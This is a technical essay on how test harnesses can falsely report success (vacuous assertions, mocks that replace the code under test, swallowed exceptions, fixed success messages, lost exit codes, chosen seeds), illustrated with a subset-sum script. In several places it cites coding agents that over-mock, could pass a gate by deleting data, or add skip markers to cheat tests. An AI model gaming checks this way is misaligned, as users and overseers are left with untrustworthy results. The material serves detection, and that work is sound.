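An exact number is best if the author knows it, because a check that the list isn't empty would still pass if 999 of the 1,000 cases disappeared. For lists that vary in length, the author has to choose a minimum, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that too high a minimum rejects legitimate work. They replaced a gate for financial records that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An AI agent could pass that gate by deleting all the transactions. The new gate lists the original transactions' identifiers and requires each one to be present.

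### Assertions too weak to tell right from wrong

```python
assert isinstance(actual, bool)
assert len(answers) == 1000
assert process.returncode == 0
assert abs(estimate - true_value) < 10
```

All four assertions can fail. The type check rejects a `solve` that returns "banana", the length check rejects one that loses some answers, and the exit-code check rejects a program that crashes. But a `solve` that returns `False` for everything would pass all four. A useful check can stay, but it needs an added comparison with an independent answer.

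A tolerance of 10 may be sensible or absurd, depending on the scale. If the true value is a distance of several thousand kilometres, an error of 10 is small. If both numbers are probabilities between 0 and 1, they can never differ by more than 1, so the assertion can't fail for any valid estimate. The tolerance should be based on the accuracy that the user claims. The form of the inequality also matters, because Python represents undefined numerical results as NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison with NaN using `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` is false. If `error` is NaN, `assert not error > 0.001` passes, while `assert error <= 0.001` fails.

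Checks of structure have a similar weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a gate that accepted an operating manual with seven required headings and nothing under any of them. After repairing it, they later found that three gates for legal documents still had much the same fault, so a data processing agreement could pass with all its clause headings but no clauses. When a model finds a weak assertion in a harness, it should look for the same weakness elsewhere in the file.

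Assertions that something is absent are especially easy to satisfy, since a program that does nothing satisfies them. The file-access test in *Doc2Harness* confirms that the program can read an ordinary file, but that doesn't fully rule out an empty pass, so the test has two more positive controls. One confirms that the results of file reads reach the place where the test looks for leaks. The other uses a link that points inside the permitted folder, because a program that refused every link would pass the original test without checking where the forbidden link pointed. Similarly, a subset-sum harness that checks only impossible targets needs some possible ones too, because a function that always returns `False` would otherwise pass every check.

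Oswal describes a check for whether the system removes a person's details that searched the wrong place. It checked only that the raw value no longer appeared in its original field, so it could pass even if a faulty conversion copied that value into the field meant for the cleaned version. The team's test therefore searches the whole output for the value.

Running more cases helps if an assertion fails too rarely, but not if it can't fail. Suppose `solve` is wrong on one random list in 10,000. A sound harness has about a 10% chance of catching the error with 1,000 independent random cases, and is almost certain to catch it with 100,000. More cases won't help with defect A, or with `assert isinstance(actual, bool)` if `solve` always returns `False`, even though that assertion can fail in other circumstances. So the model has to find a bug that would both trigger the assertion and make the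 user's claim false.

Language models can write tests that are able to fail and tests that are not. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, the Qwen3 model's tests failed about 37% of the time on average when run against model-generated programs. Most were either lenient tests that most programs passed or demanding tests that most programs failed. Most of these tests were clearly able to fail, but a high failure rate doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test with a wrong expected answer also fails often.

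A further 7.2% of the tests had no explicit assertion and could fail only if the program crashed. Such a test, called a smoke test, can be legitimate. Delplanque and colleagues distinguish it from a rotten green test because its author left out the assertions on purpose. It shows that the code runs on the chosen input without raising an error, which is useful to know before starting slower tests. The subset-sum harness wouldn't qualify even as a smoke test, because its `except` clause hides the crashes. Some assertions inside ordinary programs are also harmless because they aren't meant to test anything. For example, a programmer may write `assert x is not None` only to help a type checker (a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data).

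Printed values are another legitimate substitute for assertions, provided someone reads them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied test files that coding agents wrote while fixing reported bugs. For all five models whose files they analysed, statements that print values outnumbered assertions. An agent can read that output and decide what to try next, but a user who reads only the last line could miss several hundred lines of "expected True, got False" above it.

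## When does a mock replace the thing being tested?

Defect B, the patch that makes the subset-sum harness compare `solve` with itself, relies on mocking, which replaces real code with a stand-in object or function during a test. Many mocks are harmless, so a model that finds one in a user's script needs to work out what the mock replaces.

### What mocks are for

Some code is too slow, expensive or unpredictable to run in every test. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter in a book about software engineering at Google, gives the example of an online shop that charges credit cards. Real charges would incur transaction fees on every run, so the test replaces the card service with a stand-in that always returns `true`. The test then checks that the shop's payment function returns `false` for an expired card.

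The test works even though the stand-in always returns `true`. A correct payment function checks the expiry date and returns `false` for an expired card before it contacts the card service. If the programmer forgot that check, the function would call the stand-in and return `true`, so the test would fail. But if the stand-in always returned `false`, the test would pass with or without the expiry check.

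Trenk and Bly also recommend stand-ins for web servers that may be overloaded and for code that depends on the current time. They prefer the real code when it is fast, has simple dependencies and gives the same result every time. `brute_force` meets all three conditions on lists of twelve numbers, so there is no good reason to mock it in the subset-sum harness.

Google's preference for real code came from experience. When mocking libraries first arrived there, engineers used them almost everywhere. They took several years to realise that the resulting tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. The chapter gives no figures for this.

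### How a patch changes what a name refers to

In Python, a name can refer to different functions at different times. Python's *Execution model* gives an example in which a program sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, sets `i` to 42 and then calls the function. The function prints 42 because Python looks up `i` when the function runs. Similarly, Python looks up the name `brute_force` each time it reaches the call in `run_tests`.

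Monkeypatching means replacing a function or attribute while the program runs, so that its name refers to other code. Python's `patch` does this temporarily. The *unittest.mock* documentation advises patching a name where the code looks it up, which may not be the file that defines the function.

For example, the line `from solver import solve` gives the harness its own name for the function in `solver.py`. If the harness later patches `solver.solve`, its own `solve` still refers to the original function. To replace its own `solve`, it has to patch `__main__.solve`, where `__main__` is Python's name for the script being run. If the harness had used `import solver` and called `solver.solve(...)`, patching `solver.solve` would have worked. So a model has to read the import line together with the patch, since a patch that seems to replace the function being tested may not affect the test.

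It also has to check whether the patch is active when the comparison runs:

| Form | How long the replacement lasts |
|---|---|
| `with patch(...):` | Until the indented block ends |
| `@patch(...)` above a function | Until that function finishes |
| `@patch(...)` above a test class | During each method whose name starts with `test` |
| `patcher.start()` | Until the program calls `patcher.stop()` or `patch.stopall()` |
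| pytest's `monkeypatch.setattr(...)` | Until the test or fixture that requested it finishes |
| Plain assignment, `brute_force = solve` | Until another assignment, or the end of the program |

A patch started with `start()` can leak from one test into another. Test writers often put the matching `stop()` in the clean-up method, `tearDown`, but `unittest` skips that method if the set-up method raises an error.

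A patch can also be in a different file from the test. A pytest fixture is a function that prepares something for a test, and one marked `autouse=True` in `conftest.py` runs for every test that the file covers, even if no test mentions it. pytest's *How to monkeypatch/mock modules and environments* uses such a fixture to stop tests from sending web requests, which is a sensible precaution. The same mechanism can reproduce Defect B:

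```python
# conftest.py
import pytest
from solver import solve

@pytest.fixture(autouse=True)
def fast_oracle(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr("test_solver.brute_force", solve)
```

Someone who reads only `test_solver.py` would see an intact oracle and a correct comparison.

Searching the files for "patch" and "mock" is a good start, but it misses plain assignments, a second `def brute_force` further down the file, and a line such as `from helpers import *`, which can replace the oracle if `helpers.py` defines a function with the same name.

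### Where do the two compared values come from?

A passing test is evidence for the claim only if, after all the patches are applied, the value being judged still comes from the implementation under test and the expected value comes from somewhere else.

To apply this to Defect B, suppose `solve` always returns `False` and the harness tests it on the list 3, 9, 14 with the target 17. The right answer is `True`.

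1. The `with patch` line makes `brute_force` refer to `solve`, and then `run_tests` starts.
2. The line `expected = brute_force(nums, target)` calls `solve` and gets `False`.
3. The line `actual = solve(nums, target)` calls `solve` again and gets `False`.
4. The assertion, even with Defect A repaired, compares `False` with `False` and passes.

Python restores the real oracle when the block ends, so a user who tries `brute_force([3, 9, 14], 17)` before or after the run gets the right answer and could reasonably conclude that the oracle works. Printing `brute_force is solve` inside `run_tests` would show `True`, revealing the substitution. But `False` wouldn't rule out a substitution, because `patch("__main__.brute_force", side_effect=solve)` replaces `brute_force` with a mock object that forwards every call to `solve`.

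A very similar line, `patch("__main__.brute_force", wraps=brute_force)`, can be harmless because the mock it installs forwards calls to the real oracle and records them.

To repair Defect B, the user can delete the `with patch` line and call `run_tests()` directly. Someone may have added the patch just to save time, but a thousand calls to the oracle on twelve numbers should take only seconds. Running fewer cases would be a better way to speed up the script.

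In the reverse case, the expected answers are sound but the harness has replaced the solver:

```python
answers = [True, False, True]
with patch("__main__.solve", side_effect=answers):
    for (nums, target), expected in zip(cases, answers):
        assert solve(nums, target) == expected
```

Here `solve` refers to a stub, a stand-in that returns preset values. Each call returns the next item in `answers`, and the assertion compares that item with itself. The test would pass even if the `solve` function in `solver.py` did nothing, regardless of whether the user worked out all three answers correctly by hand.

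### Mock objects that accept almost anything

If the test doesn't specify a replacement, `patch` normally creates a `MagicMock`, which accepts any arguments, creates most attributes on request and returns another mock when called. Mocks count as true by default, so `assert solve(nums, target)` passes if an unconfigured mock has replaced `solve`. An explicit comparison gives some protection. For example, `assert solve(nums, target) == True` fails because a mock normally equals only itself.

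Other `MagicMock` defaults can also satisfy weak checks. Converting a `MagicMock` to a float gives 1.0, so a probability check such as `assert 0 <= float(result) <= 1` passes. A `MagicMock` also has length 0 and yields nothing when looped over, so any assertions inside the loop never run.

Mocks also have their own assertion methods, such as `m.assert_called_once_with(2)`, which raises an error unless the program has called `m` exactly once, with the argument 2. Before Python 3.5, a typo such as `m.assret_called_once_with(2)` created a new attribute and passed. Python now raises an `AttributeError` for unrecognised names that begin with "assert" or one of four common misspellings.

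A test writer could also easily leave out the `assert_` prefix and write `m.called_once_with(2)`, which looks right but only created another mock. *Raise an AttributeError when the assert_ prefix is forgotten when using Mock* (Klein, 2023) extended the protection to these names. LIGO's *Fix call to mock.called_once_with in tests* repairs a broken test that this mistake had hidden until Python 3.12. The current documentation still covers only names that begin with "assert" or a misspelling of it, so a model that relied on the documentation could wrongly expect a missing prefix to pass silently in recent versions. Setting `unsafe=True` turns off both protections.

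Leaving out the parentheses still raises no error. The line `m.assert_called` refers to the method without calling it, so it checks nothing. The linter Ruff has a rule that catches this, described in Astral's *invalid-mock-access*.

A specification limits how a test can use a mock. With `spec`, reading an attribute that the real object lacks raises an error, but the mock's methods and attributes are themselves unrestricted. `autospec=True` restricts those too, and requires the arguments in each call to fit the real function. This helps when someone renames a method or changes its arguments, because an ordinary mock would still accept the old calls and the tests would pass on broken code.

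`autospec` doesn't detect attributes that an object gets only when it is constructed, and it doesn't restrict attributes whose default is `None`. More importantly for a user's claim, it doesn't check whether returned values are right. `patch("__main__.solve", autospec=True, return_value=True)` rejects a call with three arguments but returns `True` for every call that matches the function's signature.

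By default, `patch` raises an error if the function it is meant to replace doesn't exist, but `create=True` turns off that check. If a user claims to have written `fast_solve`, a harness containing `patch("solver.fast_solve", return_value=True, create=True)` can pass even though `solver.py` has no such function. The documentation warns that this option lets people write passing tests for code that doesn't exist.

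### How often do coding agents use mocks?

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,254,878 commits made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Coding agents wrote or co-wrote 48,563 of them. Among commits that added or changed test files, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

Some of that gap could come from the kinds of projects that use agents, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors in the same repository. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, an effect they classed as small. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible.

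They also looked at the kinds of stand-in in the 496 repositories where agents had added at least one. The table shows the share of repositories in which each group had used the three most common kinds:

| Kind, judged by its name in the code | Agents | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | 95% | 91% |
| Fake (a simplified working version) | 32% | 57% |
| Spy (records how the program calls it) | 33% | 51% |

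Hora and Robbes suggest that agents use a narrower range. That may be true, but a group with more commits has more chances to use each kind at least once. In the repositories with fewer agent commits, the median number of commits that added mocks was 1 for agents and 12 for others, so the table probably exaggerates the difference.

The method identifies mocks mainly from words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names of variables and functions. Hora and Robbes checked 100 commits by hand and found it was right in 94. It would count Defect B, because it also recognises `with patch`, but it would miss a plain `brute_force = solve`. The comparison group may also include code that people copied from a chatbot without crediting it.

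Hora and Robbes didn't examine whether the mocks were appropriate, and they leave test quality to future work. Stand-ins for a payment service and for the solver both count as mocks, so the 36% figure doesn't estimate how many agent-written tests are empty. It also comes from established software projects, not scripts written to support a discovery.

Ning and colleagues did examine quality when they compared models and agents. They sorted 660 failures in generated mocks, stubs and assertions into ten types, all of which occurred in tests that passed. They conclude that models and agents create mocks merely to satisfy the tests. This is stronger evidence that a passing test can contain a bad mock, but it doesn't show how often a mock replaces the code behind a user's claim.

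Instructions to agents may help limit mocking. One project in Hora and Robbes's sample, browser-use, tells its agents never to mock anything in tests except the language model. They found only five agent commits that added mocks in that project, and three of those involved the language model.

### Telling a harmless mock from a disqualifying one

A mock is harmless if the code it replaces is not part of the claim, and a wrong implementation would still produce a wrong value at the assertion. Suppose `solve` calls a function named `search` to find the answer, then calls `save_to_cloud` to upload it:

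```python
with patch("solver.save_to_cloud"):                # harmless
    assert solve([3, 9, 14], 10) is False

with patch("solver.search", return_value=False):   # disqualifying
    assert solve([3, 9, 14], 10) is False
```

In the first test, `search` runs. If it wrongly finds a selection that adds up to 10, `solve` returns `True` and the assertion fails. The mock only prevents an upload, which would be slow and could fail for reasons unrelated to subset sum. In the second test, the stub supplies the answer, and `search`, which contains the algorithm behind the claim, never runs. A coverage report would still include `solve`, because that part of the user's code does run.

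A harmless mock still has to behave enough like the real dependency. Trenk and Bly give the example of a stand-in database that ignores everything the program saves and always returns empty results. If the program depends on stored data, the user could learn very little about it from a test that uses this mock. Where practical, the model can suggest one additional test with the real dependency.

Good mocks can also help a model write better tests, because they record how developers expect a dependency to behave. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) gave language models this information from existing tests. The resulting tests caught some deliberately introduced faults that the developers' own tests and two other sets of generated tests had missed. Generating them cost about 5–15% more than generating tests without the mocking information.

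Whether a mock invalidates a test depends on the claim being tested. If the user claimed that `solve` reliably uploads its results, replacing `search` with a stub would be a reasonable way to keep the test fast, but replacing `save_to_cloud` would remove the code that needed testing.

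## How do errors and failed checks turn into a success message?

Suppose the user has removed the patch and the stray parentheses from the subset-sum harness, so that it compares `solve` with a real oracle. A wrong answer now raises an `AssertionError`. The user may still not find out, because the surrounding code can discard the error, the last line can print success anyway, or the command that launched the script can ignore the exit code.

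### How an exception travels

When a line raises an exception, Python looks for an `except` clause that matches the exception's type and belongs to a `try` block around that line. If the current function has none, Python leaves the function and looks around the line that called it, and so on up to the top level of the script. If there is no match there, the program stops with exit code 1. Once Python finds a match, it stops searching and runs that clause, and the program continues after the `try` statement unless the clause itself raises an exception.

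In Python, `AssertionError` is a kind of `Exception`, and so are the errors for dividing by zero, recursing too deeply and running out of memory. A handler for `Exception` therefore catches failed checks along with crashes. In Defect C, the handler contains only `pass`, which does nothing, so the loop moves on to the next case. This is a swallowed error, one that a program catches and ignores.

Some of the discarded crashes may be directly relevant to the user's claim. For example, the textbook table method for subset sum can run out of memory when the numbers are large. That crash is good evidence that the method doesn't scale, but a harness with Defect C would hide it.

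A handler can also record a failure and pass it on:

```python
except Exception:                # Defect C: the failure disappears
    pass
```

```python
except Exception as error:       # repaired
    print("failed on", nums, target, repr(error))
    raise
```

The bare `raise` re-raises the same exception, so the program stops before it reaches the success message, and the user has the input that caused the error. Deleting the `try` and `except` lines would work too.

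Searching for `pass` won't find every swallowed error. `contextlib.suppress(Exception)` has the same effect as Defect C, and a `return` inside a `finally` block discards any exception on its way through. If the harness runs its cases in a thread pool, Python stores each exception until the program asks for that case's result, which some scripts never do. A handler can also substitute a good value for a missing one:

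```python
try:
    from solver import solve
except ImportError:
    solve = brute_force
```

If `solver.py` is missing, the harness catches the `ImportError`, as code normally does for an optional package, then tests the oracle against itself and passes.

### Standard names and linter rules

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware faults, has an entry for Defect C. *CWE-390*, "Detection of Error Condition Without Action", covers programs that detect a specific error and do nothing about it. One of its examples is a Java handler that contains only a comment explaining that the handler is there so the code will compile.

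A related entry, MITRE's *CWE-636*, describes "failing open", in which a program responds to a problem by falling back to a less secure state than it could have chosen. The usual motive is to keep things working, and the entry warns that administrators get a false sense of security. The definition is about security, but by analogy, a test harness fails open if it reports PASS whenever it can't determine the result.

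Linters catch the obvious forms, though no single rule here covers them all. Pylint's *bare-except / W0702* and Ruff's *bare-except (E722)* (2023) both flag a bare `except:`, which catches more than `except Exception`, including the `KeyboardInterrupt` that Python raises when the user presses Ctrl-C. But Pylint's page recommends `except Exception:` to anyone who wants to catch all program errors, and a user who followed that advice in a test loop would introduce Defect C.

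Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* does flag Defect C, because it covers handlers that catch `Exception` or `BaseException`. It doesn't cover bare handlers, although its documentation said otherwise until Ruff's developers corrected it in August 2025, so a project needs both rules. BLE001 also exempts handlers that log the full error. That is sensible for a web server, but it means a harness can log a thousand errors and then print "1000/1000 PASSED" without being flagged.

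### How common are swallowed errors in tests?

`except` clauses that swallow errors seem to be rare in the tests of established projects. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) counted `try`/`except` blocks in 121,447 test methods from 15 of the most popular Python projects on GitHub. It found them in 2% of the methods, and in 6% of 642 tests that developers had labelled as reproducing a particular bug. These figures include harmless handlers, so the share of test methods that swallow errors in their own `except` clauses must be lower. The figures wouldn't include handlers in shared helper functions.

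Tests written by language models may be similar. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports 512 detections of test smells (signs of poor test design), only one of which was for exception handling.

The evidence on code in general is less reassuring. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran an automatic scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files matched by language and size. It flagged exception handling 263 times in the AI files and 185 times in the human ones. Parris suggests that training rewards programs that run to the end over programs that crash, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. The scanner flags patterns by rule, and some of them will be intentional.

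None of these studies covers the scripts that people write with a chatbot to support a discovery. Swallowed errors may be more common in those scripts because the people who write them have more need for error handlers. A framework such as pytest runs the remaining tests after one fails, but a hand-written loop stops at the first failure unless the author adds a handler.

### Success messages that ignore the checks

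Printing a fixed message at the end, as in Defect E, is reasonable in a script that stops at the first failure, but Defect C prevents this script from stopping. The total in the message is also fixed, so if the user cut the loop to ten cases to save time, the script would still print a total of a thousand.

A message with real numbers in it can be just as empty:

```python
passed = 0
for nums, target in cases:
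    passed += 1
    try:
        assert solve(nums, target) == brute_force(nums, target)
    except AssertionError:
        print("mismatch on", nums, target)
print(f"{passed}/{len(cases)} PASSED")
```

This counter records attempts. Moving `passed += 1` below the assertion, inside the `try` block, makes it count passes.

Other summaries are correct for wrong answers but lose the crashes:

```python
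results = []
for nums, target in cases:
    try:
        results.append(solve(nums, target) == brute_force(nums, target))
    except Exception:
        continue
print("ALL PASSED" if all(results) else "FAILED")
```

A wrong answer adds `False` to the list, and the script prints FAILED. A crash adds nothing, so if `solve` crashes on every case, the list stays empty and the script prints ALL PASSED.

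*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes the same fault in a professional system, an automatic gate that decided whether a build of an industrial monitoring system could proceed. One of its databases had not started properly, so every check that read from it raised an error, and the gate recorded those checks as unavailable. It then counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result. Neither of the two checks for false alarms had run, so the gate counted no violations and that part passed. A second part, which ran six of its eight checks, failed only if the combined result equaled `False`. The value for "no answer" does not equal `False`, so this part would have passed even with no results.

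The gate approved builds in this state for about two weeks. The only outward sign was that it finished in 48 seconds, because it skipped much of the work. Jeon's repair compares the number of checks that ran with the number defined, and adds a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the build. After this change, the next build failed. Jeon also recommends testing any such gate on an input where every case errors, because the fault doesn't show when everything works.

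*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar gap in a personal-assistant system with 827 automatic checks. The summary counted only results marked "fail", so a check that raised an exception was not counted, and the system could still print that all its rules held. Another 67 checks had been running empty strings instead of code for months. Both reports are case studies by people examining their own systems, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs.

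A sound summary for the subset-sum harness counts a crash as a failure and checks that all the cases were there:

```python
failures = []
for nums, target in cases:
    try:
        actual = solve(nums, target)
    except Exception as error:
        actual = error
    if actual != brute_force(nums, target):
        failures.append((nums, target, actual))
print(f"{len(cases) - len(failures)} of {len(cases)} passed")
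sys.exit(1 if failures or len(cases) != 1000 else 0)
```

The oracle is outside the `try` block, so if it crashes, the run stops. The last line sets the exit code because a script that collects failures and then ends normally exits with code 0. Writing `sys.exit(len(failures))` looks neater, but on Linux and macOS exit codes wrap around to 0 after 255, so exactly 256 failures would give exit code 0.

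### The verdict outside the test file

The user may not run the harness directly. If there is a shell script, a Makefile or a build configuration, the model should read the command that launches the harness, because it can replace a correct exit code with a different one. Suppose `harness.py` fails and exits with code 1. By default, these commands return:

```bash
python harness.py                   # 1, from Python
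python harness.py | tee log.txt     # 0, from tee
python harness.py; echo "finished"  # 0, from echo
python harness.py || true           # 0, from true
```

The second line is an easy mistake for a user who wants to save the output to a file. The shell returns the status of the last command in the pipeline, `tee`, which succeeds if it saves the output, even when that output records a failure. In the Bash shell, `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline return the failure instead. Shell safeguards need checking on the machine that will run them. Wu describes a watchdog script whose error alarm never fired inside functions, because the Mac it ran on had an old version of Bash and the script lacked an extra setting.

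Python wrappers can lose the exit code too. `subprocess.run(["python", "harness.py"])` raises no error when the harness fails, so the failure goes unnoticed unless the author adds `check=True` or inspects the return code. The inspection can also accept too many codes, as in `assert result.returncode in (0, 1)`. *ProgramBench* has a lint rule against such lists. They are occasionally right, since the search program `grep` exits with code 1 when it finds nothing, but a user who relies on one should be able to say what each code means.

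Some scripts search the output for a word instead. Hill mentions a gate that looked for "Tests " and matched the tally line whether the tests had passed or failed. Searching for "passed" has the same problem, because pytest's summary line counts the passes alongside the failures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), a coding agent ran the same 93 tests four times, with 16, 3, 1 and finally 0 failures. pytest returned exit code 1 for the first three runs and 0 for the last, but a search for "passed" would have matched all four times. Treating the absence of "failed" as success is also unreliable, because a program that never started prints nothing and would pass the check.

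Test runners can also leave tests out of the result they report. pytest exits with code 0 even if it skips every test it has collected. Skipping is reasonable when a test needs hardware or data that the user doesn't have, but the condition for skipping can be wrong. Hill's build downloaded files that six tests needed, then pointed the tests to a folder that didn't exist, so the tests were skipped in the same job that had downloaded their files. The job's log didn't include a count of skipped tests.

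An expected-failure marker, such as `xfail` in pytest, makes the test runner accept a failure. If the marker is on the comparison between `solve` and the oracle, a wrong answer appears as "xfailed" and the exit code is 0. The marker is legitimate for a known limitation that isn't part of the claim. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, treats adding skip or expected-failure markers to existing tests as a sign that the agent is cheating. In a user's script, the model can simply ask why each marker is there and check the number of skipped and xfailed tests as well as the colour of the result.

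Python also removes every `assert` statement if the user runs `python -O harness.py` or sets the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE`. In `assert solve(nums, target) == expected`, the call to `solve` is part of the statement, so `solve` never runs. `unittest` methods such as `assertEqual` still work because they are ordinary function calls. An explicit `if actual != expected: raise AssertionError` also works, and is safer than `assert` in a script that other people will run.

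### When catching an error is legitimate

Exceptions are common in Python, so a model that flagged every `except` would raise many false alarms. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) analysed the test suites of 25 Python systems and found that 21.4% of the 5,372 methods the tests executed raised an exception at least once.

Some tests are supposed to provoke an error. If `solve` should reject a target that isn't a number, a user might write:

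```python
try:
    solve([3, 9, 14], "ten")
    assert False, "no error raised"
except Exception:
    pass
```

This test can't fail, because if `solve` accepts the bad target, `assert False` raises an `AssertionError` and the handler swallows that too. Hora and Fraser recommend `assertRaises`, which fails if the error doesn't occur; pytest's equivalent is `with pytest.raises(TypeError):`. *Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages* (2026) lists the same kind of repair for Java. Before accepting such a test, a reader should check that it names a specific type of error and that the block contains only the one call. With `pytest.raises(Exception)`, a misspelled function name would pass, and any assertion in the block after the call that raises the error never runs.

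Combining two checks can disable one of them. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) describes a test that expects both a warning and an exception from the same code. Python closes the inner check first. If that is the warning check, it skips looking for the warning because an exception is in progress, so the test passes whether or not the warning appeared.

Clean-up code, such as deleting temporary files, normally goes in a `finally` block, which runs after both success and failure and then lets any exception continue. This is acceptable if the block contains no `return`, `break` or `continue` that would discard the exception. A handler that ignores an error while deleting a file is also fine if its `try` block contains only the deletion.

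A harness may also catch failures so that it can report all of them. A failed assertion normally ends its test at once, and *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) found that 19.1% of failed tests stopped this way before running all their code. The study wrapped each assertion in a handler to keep the tests running. In a user's script, every failure caught this way has to count toward the final verdict, as it does in the repaired summary above.

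Retries make sense for a network request that sometimes times out. The harness should limit the number of attempts, catch only the temporary error, and raise an exception if the last attempt fails. But retries can also hide wrong answers. If `solve` makes random choices and is wrong half the time, a harness that allows five attempts will pass it on about 97% of cases. If the claim is about speed, a timeout is a result, so the harness should record it as a failure instead of trying again.

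## When do a chosen seed or chosen inputs decide the result?

Suppose the user repairs the assertion, the patch, the error handler and the final message, so that the subset-sum harness compares `solve` with a real oracle and counts the failures correctly. It can still pass an incorrect `solve`, because it only tests the lists and targets that its own code generates. The two lines marked D control those cases. One fixes the seed, and the other builds every target from numbers in the list.

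### What a fixed seed is for

With `random.seed(42)`, the harness tests the same thousand lists on every run. This is normally good practice because if case 317 fails, the user can rerun the script and use the same list to look for the bug. *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Computational Research* advises researchers to record the seed of any analysis that involves randomness, so that others can reproduce the results exactly.

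Someone who can repeat a run can also try other seeds and keep the one whose result they like. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* gives the example of a random walk, a simulation that moves one step up or down at random. With seed 439, it takes ten steps up in a row, which a fair walk does about once in a thousand tries. A reader who saw only that run could badly misjudge the program, although the code has no bug.

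A seed of 42 looks the same in the file whether the user typed it out of habit or chose it after trying others. *Enhancing accessibility*, a paper on software that answers questions about diabetic eye disease, reports the accuracy of one model under five seeds. The average was 86.32%. Seed 42 did best, with 87.41%, and the researchers used it for all their later experiments. They published all five results, so a reader can see that the chosen seed is about a point above average, which the later code alone would not show.

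Reading the script reveals a search for a passing seed only if the search code is still there, such as a loop that tries seeds and stops at the first one that passes. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases contained code for finding the best seed. An odd-looking seed doesn't prove that someone searched for it, since NumPy's *Random sampling* recommends very large, unique seeds.

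Selection can also happen with a single seed. Suppose the user ran the script with seed 42 and fixed failures until everything passed. The user was then choosing between versions of `solve` by how well they did on the lists that seed produced. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image-recognition models, suggests that many published results may be overstated because of this kind of trial and error.

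The model can ask how the user picked the seed, how many others they tried, and whether they changed `solve` after seeing the results. A run on a fresh seed is better evidence than the user's answers because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

### The arithmetic of picking a seed

Suppose an incorrect `solve` gives a wrong answer on each random input with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that it passes all *N* inputs is:

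(1 − *q*)^*N*

If the user tries *k* seeds, the probability that at least one run passes is:

1 − (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*)^*k*

If `solve` is wrong on 1% of inputs and the harness tests it on 100 random cases, `solve` passes under any one seed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It fails under a given seed with probability 63%, and under all ten of a user's seeds with probability 0.63^10, or about 1%. A user who tries ten seeds therefore has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes.

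With 1,000 cases, the same `solve` passes under only about one seed in 23,000. A user who tries ten seeds has about a one in 2,300 chance of finding one that passes, and would need to try about 16,000 for an even chance.

| Error rate *q* | Cases *N* | Passes under one seed | Passes under at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 99% |

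The last row shows that the result depends almost entirely on *q* times *N*. Running 1,000 cases makes seed-picking impractical for a program that is wrong 1% of the time, but a program that is wrong 0.1% of the time is about as likely to pass those 1,000 cases as the first program is to pass 100. This matters for the subset-sum claim that `solve` is right on every list, because even a rare error would make it false.

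The first formula also gives a bound on the error rate after a run with no failures. Setting (1 − *q*)^*N* to 0.05 gives *q* of roughly 3/*N*. With any higher error rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. So after 1,000 fresh random cases without a failure, the model can put the error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. After 100 such cases, the bound is about 3%.

The bound doesn't hold for a seed the user selected. If the user tried ten seeds and showed the model one that passed, the bound weakens to about 5.3/*N*. If nobody remembers how many seeds the user tried, the model can't compute a bound and needs a new run.

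### How much seeds move machine-learning results

When a user claims to have trained a better model, the seed usually sets the model's starting state or the order of its training data, and the harness reports a score. Reporting the best score from several seeds overstates how good the method is. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing seeds that make a new method look better than a baseline when it isn't.

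In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also pointed to published papers that had reported only the top few of several runs.

A lucky seed can reverse a comparison. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two systems that find names in text. The first had a published score of 91.21% and the second 90.94%, and the first system's creators had concluded that theirs was significantly better. Over many seeds, the first system's median was 90.64% and the second's was 90.81%. None of the first system's 86 reruns reached its published score. Reimers and Gurevych accept that a fixed seed makes a result reproducible, but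 see "no justification for choosing one seed value over another".

The practice continued despite the warnings. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined 85 language-processing papers and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. Bethard classes using one fixed seed for "replicability" as a risky use.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measures the effect of seed-picking across about two thousand datasets, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For random forests, which make random choices during training, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average raised the reported AUC by 0.016, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Seed-picking had no effect on logistic regression, which gave the same result under every seed.

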